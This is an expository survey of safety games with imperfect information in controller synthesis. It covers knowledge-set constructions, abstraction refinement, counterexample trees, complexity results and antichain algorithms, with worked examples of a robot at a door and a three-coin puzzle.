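# Abstraction refinement for safety games with imperfect information

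## Safety games in which the controller sees only part of the state

A safety game is played between a controller and its environment. The controller wins if play never enters an error state, whatever the environment does. Computer scientists use such games for synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it must do. The controller represents the program and the environment represents everything the program has to cope with, so a winning strategy is a program that meets its requirement by construction. Test cases have included hard-disk drivers, robot controllers and communication protocols.

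Much of the theory assumes that the controller sees the whole state of the game, but real controllers rarely do, because sensors have limited precision and one process in a concurrent system cannot read another's private variables. In a game with imperfect information (also called incomplete information or partial observation), the controller sees only an observation of the state. Such games are much harder to solve. *Synthesis and Control of Infinite-State Systems with Partial Observability* (Dimitrova 2013) explains that an algorithm for a finite game must track every state the controller cannot rule out, which can make the problem exponentially larger. With infinitely many states, the problem can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. This happens with control problems for timed automata, which are finite machines with real-valued clocks, even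 though algorithms can solve the same problems under full observation.

Abstraction refinement is one way to approach these games. An algorithm solves a small, coarse version of the game, and if the controller loses, it looks for the cause and adds detail where the coarseness was responsible. Dimitrova describes a 2008 paper, written with Bernd Finkbeiner, as the first to apply abstraction to games with imperfect information. Refinement is harder in these games because the controller can lose the coarse version for lack of information as well as for lack of good moves, and the information may be missing because the abstraction omits it or because the sensors don't provide it.

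### States, turns and observations

Each state of the game is either a controller state or an environment state, depending on whose turn it is. In a controller state, the controller picks one of finitely many actions, which determines the next state, always an environment state. In an environment state, the environment picks any allowed successor, which can be a state of either kind. Some states are initial and some are error states. A play is the resulting infinite sequence of states, and the controller wins if the play contains no error state.

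What the controller sees enters the model as an equivalence relation on states, which holds between two states when they look the same. Dimitrova imposes three conditions on it:

- States that look the same belong to the same player.
- Controller states that look the same offer the same actions, so the controller always knows which of its actions are legal.
- Different actions lead to states that look different, so the controller always knows what it has just done.

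An infinite game has too many states to list, so it is described symbolically, with a finite list of variables and logical formulas that relate their values before a move to their values after it. For example, the formula x′ = x + 2 describes infinitely many moves. Some of the variables are observable, and two states look the same to the controller exactly when they agree on all of the observable variables.

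A strategy for the controller is a rule that maps each history, the finite stretch of play so far, to an action. Write obs(h) for the sequence of observations along a history h. A strategy f is observation-based if

obs(h) = obs(h′) implies f(h) = f(h′),

that is, if it gives the same action after any two histories that look the same to the controller. The controller wins the game if some observation-based strategy avoids the error states in every play, from every initial state and against every behaviour of the environment.

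In this definition, the controller makes an observation at every step, so it can count steps even when nothing visible changes. Dimitrova also defines variants in which the controller notices only its own turns, or only visible changes. The environment sees the full state. Doyen and Raskin argue in *Games with Imperfect Information* that the environment's full view does not affect whether the controller has a deterministic winning strategy. Such a strategy must win against every possible sequence of environment moves, including those that a less informed environment could make by chance.

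### A robot and a door

This example, simplified from one in Dimitrova's dissertation, shows what goes wrong when the controller sees only part of the state. A robot moving on a plane must get from the left half of a room to the right half.

- It starts at x = 0, with y equal to 0 or 1.
- Its actions are north and south, which change y by 1, and east and west, which change x by 2.
- A wall stands at x = 5. The door in it is open only where 0 < y < 2, and crossing the wall anywhere else is an error.
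- After four moves, and from then on, x must be at least 6. Going back west through the wall is an error too.
- The outer walls make x ≤ −1, x ≥ 9, y ≤ −4 and y ≥ 4 errors.

The robot sees x but not y or the counter that records how many moves it has made. The environment carries out each move according to fixed rules, so its only choice is the starting value of y.

Reaching x = 6 takes three moves east, through x = 2 and x = 4, and the third crosses the wall. That leaves one of the four moves spare. Since y is a whole number, the robot must be at y = 1 when it crosses. The possible plans are few enough to list.

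| Moves before the crossing | Start at y = 0 | Start at y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| East twice, nothing else | Hits the wall at y = 0 | Passes at y = 1 |
| East twice and north once, in any order | Passes at y = 1 | Hits the wall at y = 2 |
| East twice and south once, in any order | Hits the wall at y = −1 | Hits the wall at y = 0 |
| Any longer detour | Too late | Too late |

A robot that could see y would win from either start. From y = 0 it goes north once and then east three times; from y = 1 it goes straight east. Once through the door, it can shuttle between x = 6 and x = 8 forever.

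A robot that sees only x cannot win. Its moves completely determine x, so the same moves produce the same observations from both starts. An observation-based strategy must then choose the same next move from both, so it amounts to one fixed list of moves. Let d be the net distance north that the list covers before the crossing. The robot needs d = 1 to succeed from y = 0 and d = 0 to succeed from y = 1, so no single list works for both. Choosing between the two plans by a coin toss succeeds with probability only 1/2 from each start.

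In Dimitrova's original game, y may start at any real number between 0 and 1. The simplified game keeps only the two end points, because going straight fails only from y = 0 and going north once fails only from y = 1. Both choices lead through the door from every value in between.

The example also shows that there may be no winning strategy for either player in such games. Here the choice of y counts as the environment's first move. If the environment chooses y = 0, the plan with one move north beats it, and if it chooses y = 1, the straight plan does. No single plan beats everything the environment might do. In a safety game with full observation and no chance moves, one player always has a winning strategy. With imperfect information, proving that the controller cannot win is therefore not the same as finding a winning strategy for the environment, and counterexamples have to take a different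 form.

The game becomes winnable if the robot has a sensor, yo, that shows the value of y at the first moment and reads 0 from then on, whatever y is. If the first reading is 0, the robot goes north and then east three times. If it is 1, the robot goes straight east.

This strategy needs memory. If the robot chose its action from the current values of x and yo alone, then starting from y = 0 it would read 0 throughout. A move north changes neither x nor the reading, so a robot that went north once would keep going north until time ran out, and one that never went north would hit the wall. Moving south or west does not help. One bit of memory, recording whether the first move is over, is enough. A robot that delays its detour until x = 4 has to remember the first reading instead. In general, the robot can work out the current y from that reading and its own moves since, so seeing y once at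 the start is as useful as seeing it throughout, provided the robot keeps a record.

In another example from Doyen and Raskin, the controller must reach a goal as well as avoid an error. Three coins lie on a table, two heads up and one tails up. Each turn, the controller names one coin to flip, and it learns only how many coins show heads. It must get three heads without ever getting three tails. It can always win by flipping the coins in turn and flipping a coin back if the number of heads has dropped, but it must remember which coins it has tried. If the opponent may also swap the two other coins after each flip, no deterministic strategy works, though a randomized one wins with probability 1.

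### Working backwards from the errors

When the controller sees the full state, a short computation finds every state from which it can win. Let T be the set of all states that are not error states. For a set Z of states, define the controllable predecessors of Z as

Cpre(Z) = { s : there is an action a such that every state that can follow s under a lies in Z }.

These are the states from which the controller can force play into Z in one round, meaning its own action and the environment's reply. Then compute

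W₀ = T, Wᵢ₊₁ = T ∩ Cpre(Wᵢ).

The set Wᵢ contains the states from which the controller can stay safe for at least i more rounds. Each set lies inside the one before. In a finite game every pass either removes a state or changes nothing, so the sequence stops changing after at most as many passes as T has states. The final set W is the winning region, and it is a fixed point, W = T ∩ Cpre(W). Doyen and Raskin state that the computation takes linear time. As Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)*, solvers often start from the error states instead, add every state from which the environment can force an error, and take the complement at the end.

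The controller wins by picking, in each state of W, an action that keeps the game in W. This strategy needs no memory because the action depends only on the current state.

In the robot example, a state is (x, y, k), where k counts the moves made. The first pass removes, among others, every state (4, y, 3) with y other than 1, because a move east from there hits the wall and any other move leaves x below 6 after the fourth move. Later passes work back towards the start. The initial states, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are never removed, so the algorithm finds that the robot wins from either. This is correct if the robot sees y.

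After two moves, a robot at x = 4 may be in state (4, 0, 2) or state (4, 1, 2). Both states are in the winning region, but only north works in the first and only east works in the second. The definition of Cpre allows this because the action can be chosen separately for each state s. A robot that sees only x cannot tell these states apart, and no single action works in both.

Comparing winning actions one observation at a time is no cure. At the start, east keeps the robot in the winning region for both values of y, and so it does at x = 2. Only at x = 4 do the two states call for different actions, by which time the robot has used up its chance to avoid the conflict. (Going north at the start would not have avoided it either, since that loses at once from y = 1.)

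A stricter rule, which admits a state only if one action works in every state that looks the same, would reject too many states. No action works in some states with x = 4 and a sensor reading of 0, such as (4, 3, 3), so the rule would reject every state with that position and reading. It would declare even the game with the sensor yo lost, although the robot wins it, because the rule ignores what the robot has learned along the way. The analysis should instead use the knowledge set, which contains only those look-alike states that are still possible given the whole history.

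### Abstraction and refinement under full observation

Even with full observation, the backward computation is impractical if the state space is enormous, and it may never terminate if the space is infinite. Abstraction groups the concrete states into a manageable number of abstract states, which gives a smaller game to solve. The abstraction must be sound, meaning that if the controller wins the abstract game, it also wins the concrete one. The standard way to ensure this is to strengthen the environment and weaken the controller in the abstract game.

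Two kinds of transition between groups make that precise. A may transition leads from group A to group B if some concrete state in A has a move into B. A must transition exists only if every concrete state in A has such a move. The abstract environment gets all the may transitions, and the abstract controller gets only the must transitions. The concrete controller can then copy any move of the abstract controller, and the abstract environment can copy any move of the concrete environment. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2005) argues this for a wider class of games that includes chance. *AbsSynthe* (2014) applies the same principle to games that arise from digital circuits.

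A loss in the abstract game does not prove that the controller loses the concrete game. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) adapted to games a verification method from *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues. A counterexample in verification can be a single bad run, but in a game it is a strategy for the environment. For safety games, this strategy is a finite tree with a branch for each choice of the controller. According to Dahrendorf's *Summary* (2008) of the method, the algorithm works from the leaves of the tree to its root and marks the concrete states from which the environment can carry out the strategy. If any state at the root remains marked, the controller loses the concrete game. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, and the algorithm splits groups of concrete states to separate marked from unmarked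 states and starts again.

In the robot example with y fully visible and a start at y = 1, an abstraction can group all positions with x < 6 while keeping y and the move counter exact. A move east may leave this group (from x = 4) or stay inside it (from x = 0), so the abstract environment can keep the robot in the group for four moves east, until time runs out. This counterexample is impossible in the concrete game. To end at x < 6, the robot must begin the last of the four moves at x < 4, the one before at x < 2, the one before that at x < 0, and the first at x < −2, but it starts at x = 0. Splitting the group at these values removes the counterexample.

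In 2007, de Alfaro and Roy proposed an alternative that does not use counterexamples. As Neis (2008) describes it in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, the algorithm computes two regions of the abstract game: the groups from which the controller certainly wins, and the larger set from which it may win. The controller wins the game if an initial group is in the smaller region and loses if none is in the larger one. Otherwise, the algorithm takes an undecided group next to the region where the controller never wins and splits off the concrete states from which the environment can force play into that region.

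According to Neis, this approach never needs a finer abstraction than the counterexample-guided one to prove a property, but the counterexample-guided one can need a finer abstraction than this approach. The difference comes from the must transitions. Suppose a group contains two states, one with a move into group B and the other with a move into group C. No single group can be reached from both states, so there is no must transition, even if B and C are equally safe. In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan address this by letting a must transition point to a set of groups, here {B, C}. The counterexample-guided method usually omits such transitions to save space, so it has to split groups more.

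Both loops always terminate on finite games. On infinite games they may keep splitting groups forever, unless the states can be suitably divided into finitely many groups, as in timed games with full observation. Both loops also assume that the controller can tell any two groups apart. With imperfect information, weakening the controller also requires that it distinguish no more in the abstract game than in the concrete one.

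## Turning the controller's knowledge into states

*The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) introduced the idea behind the standard solution for finite games with imperfect information. The solver replaces the game with a larger one, the knowledge game, whose states are the controller's knowledge sets. The controller can always work out its current knowledge set from its own observations and actions, so the knowledge game has full observation and the backward computation works on it.

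### Building the knowledge game

Let K be a knowledge set, a an action, and o an observation, treated as the set of all states that produce it. Let Post(K, a) be the set of states that can follow some state in K when the controller plays a and the environment replies. The construction has five steps.

1. Group the initial states by observation. Each group is an initial knowledge set.
2. Take a knowledge set K and an action a, and apply a to the whole set to get Post(K, a). The states in K look the same, so they all offer the same actions.
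3. Split the result by the next observation. For each observation o that occurs in it, there is one successor, K′ = Post(K, a) ∩ o. The environment chooses which successor comes next.
4. Mark K′ as an error if it contains at least one error state.
5. Repeat from each new set until no new sets appear.

One error state is enough in step 4 because a winning strategy must be safe in every play, and the controller cannot rule out the play that ends in that state. This holds even if the controller cannot see that an error has happened. The same is not true of every objective. If the controller must visit a good state infinitely often but cannot see which states are good, every knowledge set might contain a good state even though no single play visits more than one. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) point out in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* that such objectives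 need a more involved construction.

In the robot game without the sensor yo, both initial states have x = 0, so there is one initial knowledge set. Each move changes x by the same amount in both states, so the observation never splits the set and each action has exactly one successor. The table shows the two most promising plans, with states written as (x, y, k).

| Moves so far | Knowledge set | Error? |
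|---|---|---|
| None | {(0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0)} | No |
| East | {(2, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1)} | No |
| East, east | {(4, 0, 2), (4, 1, 2)} | No |
| East, east, east | {(6, 0, 3), (6, 1, 3)} | Yes, from y = 0 |
| East, east, north | {(4, 1, 3), (4, 2, 3)} | No |
| East, east, north, east | {(6, 1, 4), (6, 2, 4)} | Yes, from y = 2 |

Other plans also fail. The knowledge set always contains two consecutive values of y, and only y = 1 fits through the door, so every crossing produces a marked set, as does failing to cross in time. The backward computation therefore removes the initial knowledge set, which correctly shows that the robot cannot win.

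With the sensor, the first observation splits the initial states into {(0, 0, 0)} and {(0, 1, 0)}. Each later set also contains a single state, and the robot wins from both initial sets.

### Why the two games have the same answer

The construction relies on the theorem that the controller has a winning strategy in the knowledge game if and only if it has a winning observation-based strategy in the original game.

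The proof uses the fact that knowledge sets are exact, meaning that a state belongs to the current knowledge set exactly when some history with the same observations and actions ends in that state. This holds for the initial sets by definition. If it holds for K, then extending the histories by action a and observation o leads to exactly the states in o that follow some state of K under a, which form the set Post(K, a) ∩ o.

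Suppose first that the controller has a winning strategy in the knowledge game. In the original game, it can compute its knowledge set as it plays and take the action this strategy gives. Histories that look the same to the controller produce the same knowledge sets, so the resulting strategy is observation-based. The true state always lies in the current knowledge set, and that set is never marked, so the true state is never an error.

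Conversely, suppose that an observation-based strategy f wins the original game. Each knowledge set lies inside one observation, so a sequence of knowledge sets determines a sequence of observations, and the controller can play the action f prescribes for that sequence. If this led to a marked set, the set would contain an error state. By exactness, some history of the original game with the same observations and actions would end in that state. Since f depends only on observations, it would prescribe those same actions along that history and lose, contradicting the assumption that f wins.

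The second half needs only a finite history, because a play that violates a safety condition does so after finitely many steps. Dimitrova also proves the theorem for games with infinitely many states.

The theorem concerns deterministic strategies, but if none of them keeps the robot safe, tossing coins will not either. Chatterjee and colleagues note that in safety games, a controller can win with probability 1 only if it can win for certain. If a randomized strategy avoids errors with probability 1, every action it might choose must be safe, so the controller can fix one of those actions each time.

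### The knowledge set as memory

In the knowledge game, as in any safety game with full observation, a winning strategy needs only the current state, which here is a knowledge set. To play this strategy in the original game, the controller has to store that set and update it after each observation. If the game is finite, the controller is therefore a finite machine with at most one memory state per knowledge set.

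The three-coin game from Doyen and Raskin shows what this memory contains. HHT means that the first two coins show heads and the third shows tails.

- At the start, the knowledge set is {HHT, HTH, THH}. The controller flips coin 1. If it has not won, it sees one head, and the set becomes {THT, TTH}.
- It flips coin 1 back, which gives {HHT, HTH}. It now knows that coin 1 was not the one showing tails.
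- Flipping coin 2, and flipping it back if necessary, leaves {HHT}. Flipping coin 3 then wins.

The controller sees two heads at three different points, with three, two and one possible arrangements, and it flips a different coin each time.

If the opponent may swap the two other coins after each flip, the set of possible arrangements never shrinks below two. From {HHT, HTH}, flipping coin 2 and flipping it back leads to {HHT, THH}, because the opponent may have swapped coins 1 and 3 between the two flips. Every other choice either leaves two arrangements or risks three tails, so no deterministic strategy wins this version.

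### When neither player has a winning strategy

If the controller has no winning strategy, then every strategy f that it could use loses to some behaviour g of the environment. The environment has a winning strategy only if a single g works against all of them. The two statements differ in the order of their quantifiers:

for every f there is a g that beats f,

there is a g that beats every f.

A game is determined if each statement implies the other, as in safety games with full observation. The robot game without the sensor is not determined, because only the first statement is true of it.

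The knowledge game, however, has full observation, and in the robot's case the environment wins it. To win, the environment only has to reach a set that contains some error state, so it can leave the value of y open until the robot has finished its plan. This strategy does not carry over to the original game, where the environment must choose y at the start. The theorem still holds because an environment that knew a deterministic observation-based strategy in advance could predict the robot's moves and choose the value of y that defeats it at the start.

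The environment also needs little memory to beat one known strategy. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it needs only the current state and the number of rounds played, because some play defeats the strategy and the environment only has to track its position in that play.

The knowledge game is determined only if the environment chooses between successor sets. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) assigns that choice to neither player, and under this convention even a finite game with full observation may have no winner.

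### Trees as evidence of a loss

The environment may have no winning strategy even when the controller has none either. Dimitrova therefore uses a knowledge-based counterexample tree, with a set of states at each node, to prove that the controller cannot win.

- The root carries initial states that look the same.
- A node where the controller moves has one child for each available action.
- A node where the environment moves has a single child, which fixes the environment's choice of the next observation.
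- Every path is finite and ends at a set that contains an error state or a state with no legal move.

Any observation-based strategy picks out one path through this tree. The path ends in a set that contains an error state, and some real history that looks the same to the controller ends in that state, so the strategy loses. Dimitrova proves that every safety game has either a winning observation-based strategy or a tree of this kind, but never both.

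For the robot without the sensor, the tree has 142 leaves. Ten are plans that end early at a wall, and the other 132 end with the fourth move. The error comes from y = 0 in the leaf for three moves east, and from y = 1 in the leaf for one move north and then three east. If each node carried a single state, the root would have to fix one value of y, and one of these two branches would then lead safely through the door.

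A node may also contain fewer states than the full knowledge set, as long as each one follows from a state in the parent node. In Dimitrova's original game, a tree that tracks only the starts y = 0 and y = 1 is enough to prove the loss.

The tree branches only where the controller chooses an action. If there are finitely many actions and every path ends, the tree is finite, even when the game has infinitely many states. With infinitely many actions, every such tree may be infinite.

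### How many knowledge sets there are

A set of n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets. For n = 30, that is 1,073,741,823, and each extra state roughly doubles the number. Observations limit which of these subsets can be knowledge sets, because all states in a knowledge set look the same to the controller. If the 30 states fall into three groups of ten that look the same, there are at most 3 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 3,069 knowledge sets.

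Many of these sets may never occur in play. The robot's knowledge sets, for instance, never contain more than two states. But in some games a large share of the possible sets do occur. One such game has 30 states, numbered 0 to 29, that all look the same, and starts in state 0. In state 0, action a lets the environment stay or move to state 1, while action b forces it to stay. From every other state, both actions lead to the next state, and state 29 leads back to 0. The knowledge set then always contains 0, and it contains each other state i exactly when the controller's i-th most recent action was a. After 29 rounds, the possible action sequences give 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 different sets, just over half of all the nonempty subsets.

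A controller could avoid this explosion by always playing b, which keeps the knowledge set at {0}. Berwanger and Doyen (2008), in *On the Power of Imperfect Information*, describe games in which the controller cannot avoid it. Their building block consists of n separate loops whose lengths are the first n prime numbers. The environment secretly picks a loop and moves one step around it each round. All positions look the same, so the knowledge set contains one position from every loop, and the sets start to repeat only after as many rounds as the product of the loop lengths. Three loops, of lengths 2, 3 and 5, have 10 states and 30 knowledge sets, while ten loops have 129 states and 6,469,693,230 knowledge sets.

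In each round the controller also names a loop, and it loses if play is in that loop and completes it in that round. Suppose there are three loops, of lengths 2, 3 and 5. Round 6 completes the loops of length 2 and 3, so the controller must name the loop of length 5. Round 30 completes all three, so no choice is safe.

We can see why this requires memory by adding one more action that is safe only if the secret loop is just being completed. The controller can now win, but only by using the new action in exactly rounds 30, 60, 90 and so on. Its observations give it no information, so it has to count rounds, which takes at least 30 memory states. With ten loops, it needs more than six billion. Berwanger and Doyen conclude that there are safety games whose size is polynomial in n but whose winning strategies all need memory exponential in n.

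### How hard the problem is

Building the knowledge game takes exponential time, and solving it takes time linear in its size. The problem is therefore in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p. Berwanger and Doyen prove that it is also EXPTIME-complete, meaning that every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

Reif's own results are about games described by a machine with limited memory rather than by a list of states. The hardest of these games take doubly exponential time to solve. This fits the construction, since a memory of S bits has about 2^S configurations, which have about 2^(2^S) subsets. Reif also studied blindfold games, in which the opponent cannot change the visible part of the position. The hardest of these are complete for exponential space, so solving them takes an exponential amount of memory.

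Chatterjee and colleagues work out Reif's hardness proof in detail for games that are given as an explicit list of states and in which the controller must reach a target. The game simulates a computation on a tape with polynomially many cells. There are too many possible tape contents to give each one its own state, so the controller has to announce the symbols on the tape as the computation proceeds. The environment secretly watches one cell, and the controller loses if it lies about that cell. Because the controller doesn't know which cell is being watched, it cannot safely lie about any cell. Each state has to record only one cell, so the game stays small.

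The case of safety games remained open until Berwanger and Doyen's paper. They start from parity games, which include reachability games as a special case. In a parity game each observation has a number, and the controller wins if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. A winning strategy in the corresponding knowledge game needs no memory, and that game has fewer than 2ⁿ states. If an odd number came up more than 2ⁿ times with no smaller number in between, some knowledge set would repeat, and the environment could repeat that cycle forever and win. So it is enough to forbid such runs, which is a safety condition. The loops of prime length use few states to count the occurrences in a run, and the environment secretly chooses which odd number to count.

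This lower bound does not depend on any unproved hypothesis. The time hierarchy theorem implies that EXPTIME contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves. These problems all reduce in polynomial time to safety games with imperfect information, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves the games either. If the games were only known to be NP-complete, the same conclusion would require assuming P ≠ NP.

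The bound depends on how the game is written down. Kupferman and Vardi found that imperfect information does not raise the complexity of synthesis when the input is a formula of temporal logic. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to the compactness of formulas, which makes the problem exponential even with full observation. When the input is an explicit graph, imperfect information raises the complexity of reachability games from polynomial time to EXPTIME-complete.

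The bound is also a worst-case bound, and games without cycles are easier. *The Complexity Partial Observation Parity Games* places them in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. An algorithm can explore the tree of knowledge sets one branch at a time, and no branch is longer than the number of states.

In games with cycles, the full construction can do far more work than necessary. Berwanger and Doyen (2009), in *Imperfect-Information Games for System Design*, point out that the construction does not depend on the objective. In the 30-state example, it would list half a billion sets even if always playing b were clearly safe. Antichain algorithms avoid listing every set by storing only the largest winning ones.

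### Infinite state spaces

The theorem still holds in a game with infinitely many states, but an algorithm may be unable to carry out the construction. A single knowledge set can be infinite. In the original robot game, the first knowledge set contains a state for every real number y between 0 and 1. An algorithm can still handle this set, because the formula 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 describes it, and the algorithm can compute successors directly from formulas of linear arithmetic.

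The greater difficulty is that new sets may keep appearing forever. While the robot with the sensor yo moves back and forth beyond the door, its move counter k keeps rising, so every move produces a new knowledge set and step 5 of the construction never finishes. In this example, the exact value of k clearly stops mattering once it exceeds 3. No algorithm can find such a simplification in every game, because the general problem is undecidable.

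Some classes of infinite games are still solvable. Dimitrova gives an algorithm for safety games on lossy channel systems, in which finite machines exchange messages through unbounded queues that may lose messages. For infinite games in general, she uses the knowledge game only in proofs. Her refinement algorithm uses finitely many predicates, such as k > 3, to group the states, then forms knowledge sets only from these groups.

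## Solving the game without listing every knowledge set

Antichain algorithms leave the states of the game unchanged but store fewer knowledge sets. If the controller can win knowing only that the state lies in a set s, it can also win knowing that the state lies in a smaller set inside s, because it can ignore the extra knowledge and play the same way. An algorithm that has found s to be winning therefore need not store the subsets of s. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin (2006) used this fact to solve safety games in *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information*, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended the method to parity games.

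A single largest set is usually not enough. For instance, the robot without the sensor can win from {(4, 0, 2)} and from {(4, 1, 2)}, but not from the set containing both states. The algorithm therefore has to keep the two sets separate. A collection in which no set contains another is called an antichain.

### The controllable predecessor of an antichain

For two antichains q and q′, write q ⊑ q′ if every set in q lies inside some set in q′. The largest antichain in this order is {S}, whose only member is the set S of all states, and the smallest is the empty collection. The controllable predecessor CPre(q) consists of the largest sets s that satisfy this condition:

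there is an action a, legal in every state of s, such that for every observation o, some set s′ in q contains Post(s, a) ∩ o.

In other words, whatever the controller observes next, it will know a set in q that contains the state. That set may depend on the observation, but the action must be the same for every state in s.

The algorithm starts from {S} and applies CPre until the result stops changing. De Wulf and colleagues model an error as a state with no legal action, so the first pass discards the error states. Each antichain lies below the previous one in the order ⊑, and the last one, Win, contains the largest winning sets. The controller wins the game if, for every possible first observation, some set in Win contains all the initial states that fit that observation.

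### The four-state example, pass by pass

De Wulf and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on a game in which the controller moves in four states: 1, 2, 3 and Bad. Play starts in state 2 or state 3, and the sensor gives one of two readings, o₁ or o₂.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3, as the environment chooses | Bad | o₁ or o₂ |
| 2 | Bad | 1 | o₁ |
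| 3 | 1 | Bad | o₂ |
| Bad | No legal action | No legal action | o₁ |

In the games so far, each state had a single observation, but here state 1 can produce either reading. Real sensors often behave this way. If a thermometer shows whole degrees with an error of less than one degree, a temperature of 20.5 may appear as 20 or 21. Chatterjee and colleagues show that such a game is equivalent to an ordinary one whose states are pairs of a state and a reading.

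| Pass | Stored sets, each with an action that works | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, Bad} | |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} with a | Bad has no legal action |
| 2 | {1, 3} with a; {2} with b | Action a leads from 2 to Bad, and b leads there from 1 and 3 |
| 3 | {1} with a; {3} with a; {2} with b | After a from {1, 3}, reading o₁ leaves 1 and 2 possible, and no stored set contains both |
| 4 | The same three sets | Nothing, so the algorithm stops |

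In the first pass, b would work as well as a because both are legal in states 1, 2 and 3. The controller learns from the first reading whether play starts in 2 or 3, and both {2} and {3} are in Win, so it wins. It plays b from 2 or a from 3 to reach state 1. There it plays a, then uses the next reading to distinguish 2 from 3 again. The controller needs memory because reading o₁ can come from state 1, where it must play a, or from state 2, where it must play b.

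### What the method saves, and its worst case

This example's knowledge game has only four sets, {1}, {2}, {3} and {Bad}, so it is too small to show the benefit of the antichain algorithm. The 30-state game from the previous section shows it if we add an error state that the controller can enter only by a third action, c. The full construction still lists more than half a billion knowledge sets. The antichain algorithm discards the error state in its first pass and keeps the set of the 30 other states. Playing a or b from any of these states leads to another of them, so the second pass changes nothing and the algorithm finishes with one stored set.

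The full construction works forwards from the start and separates knowledge sets whenever play can produce them, whereas the antichain algorithm works backwards and splits a set only when some error requires it. Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues prove in *Strategy Construction for Parity Games with Imperfect Information* that the gap can be exponential for reachability games too. In a family of games with 2k + 1 states, the full construction produces about 2ᵏ sets, but the antichain algorithm stores one set per pass and stops after about k passes.

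The worst case is still exponential, as it must be for an EXPTIME-complete problem. The antichain covers at least one fewer of the 2ⁿ sets of states after every pass before the last, so there can be up to about 2ⁿ passes. The antichain can also be very large. With 30 states, the subsets of size 15 form an antichain with 155,117,520 members, about a seventh of all subsets.

A single pass can also be slow. De Wulf and colleagues compute CPre by testing the full set of states first and then smaller and smaller subsets, skipping every subset of a set that has already passed. Alternatively, an algorithm can choose a stored set for each observation and work out which states lead into the chosen sets. With k stored sets and m observations, there are up to kᵐ choices, which is ten billion when both k and m are 10. Berwanger and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm is unlikely, because deciding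 whether CPre(q) contains a set with at least n states is NP-hard, even for games with a single action. Their proof encodes a logical formula so that a large enough set picks one truth value for each variable and satisfies every clause.

### Recovering a strategy

In a safety game, the final antichain yields a strategy. The controller remembers one stored set s and plays the action a that the algorithm attached to it. After observation o, it moves to a stored set that contains Post(s, a) ∩ o. Such a set exists because CPre leaves Win unchanged. This strategy needs one memory state for each set in Win, plus one for the start. The stored set can be larger than the controller's exact knowledge set, so the controller may track the game's state less precisely than it could.

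This also gives a lower bound on the size of some antichains. In the safety game with ten loops of prime length, every winning strategy needs more than six billion memory states, so Win must contain more than six billion sets.

For objectives other than safety, the antichain can omit part of a winning strategy. Berwanger and colleagues give a game with states ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, in which the controller must reach ℓ₂ and cannot tell ℓ₀ from ℓ₁. Action a leads from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ and changes nothing in ℓ₁. Action b leads from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂. The controller wins by playing a and then b. The algorithm first finds that {ℓ₁} is winning with b, then that {ℓ₀, ℓ₁} is winning with a. Because the second set contains the first, it discards {ℓ₁} along with the instruction to play b. A controller that followed the final antichain would play a forever. This is not a problem in a safety game, because repeating a safe action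 that leads back to the same stored set keeps play safe.

### Alpaga

To keep instructions that would otherwise be lost, Berwanger and colleagues rank each set by the number of the pass in which the algorithm finds it. The controller plays the action of the lowest-ranked set that contains its knowledge set. In the three-state game, {ℓ₁} has a lower rank than {ℓ₀, ℓ₁}, so the controller switches to b once its knowledge set is {ℓ₁}.

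Parity games raise a second difficulty because the standard algorithm repeatedly removes a region of the game and solves the rest. The rest may include a set of states without including its subsets, so an antichain of largest sets cannot represent it. Berwanger and colleagues rewrite the algorithm to use only unions, intersections and CPre, which all preserve the property that subsets of winning sets are winning. Their tool, Alpaga, implements this with binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for logical functions. They know of no earlier tool for parity games with imperfect information on graphs.

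Alpaga was applied to two small programming problems and seven test games. In the first problem, a program must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock, but it cannot read the lock's status and has to track it in its own variable. Two assignments to that variable are missing. Alpaga finds that the program must set the variable to 0 after releasing the lock, and that any of the other three options works after acquiring it. In the second problem, two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time, and the first must always eventually enter after requesting to. One process is complete, and the other is missing its wait condition. Alpaga picks the one of eight candidate conditions that gives Peterson's protocol, a textbook solution.

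| Game | States | Observations | Objective | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 22 | 14 | Safety | 0.6 s |
| Mutual exclusion | 50 | 28 | Parity, 3 priorities | 57.7 s |
| Test game 6 | 11 | 9 | Parity, 10 priorities | 50.7 s |
| Test game 7 | 11 | 8 | Parity, 10 priorities | 579.0 s |

The times include building the strategy and depend heavily on the number of priorities, which are the numbers attached to observations. An 11-state game with ten priorities took ten times as long as the 50-state game with three. The measurements do not include the full construction on the same games, so they do not show how much time the antichains saved. The games are also tiny, partly because Alpaga needs an explicit list of states, and Berwanger and colleagues had to translate the two programs by hand.

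### CEDAR and weakest strategies

Alpaga produces one winning strategy, whereas Kuijper and van de Pol (2009), in *Computing Weakest Strategies for Safety Games of Imperfect Information*, compute the weakest winning strategy, which forbids as little as possible. In their model, the controller chooses a set of allowed actions instead of a single action, and the environment picks one of them. The controller loses if play reaches a state with no way to continue.

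Every winnable safety game has a weakest strategy, which allows an action at a knowledge set whenever at least one safe strategy allows it there. After any such action, play is at a knowledge set where one of these safe strategies is still safe, so the weakest strategy is safe too. This argument fails if the controller must eventually reach a goal. The controller may win by waiting ten rounds or a thousand before going there, but a strategy that allows every finite wait also allows waiting forever.

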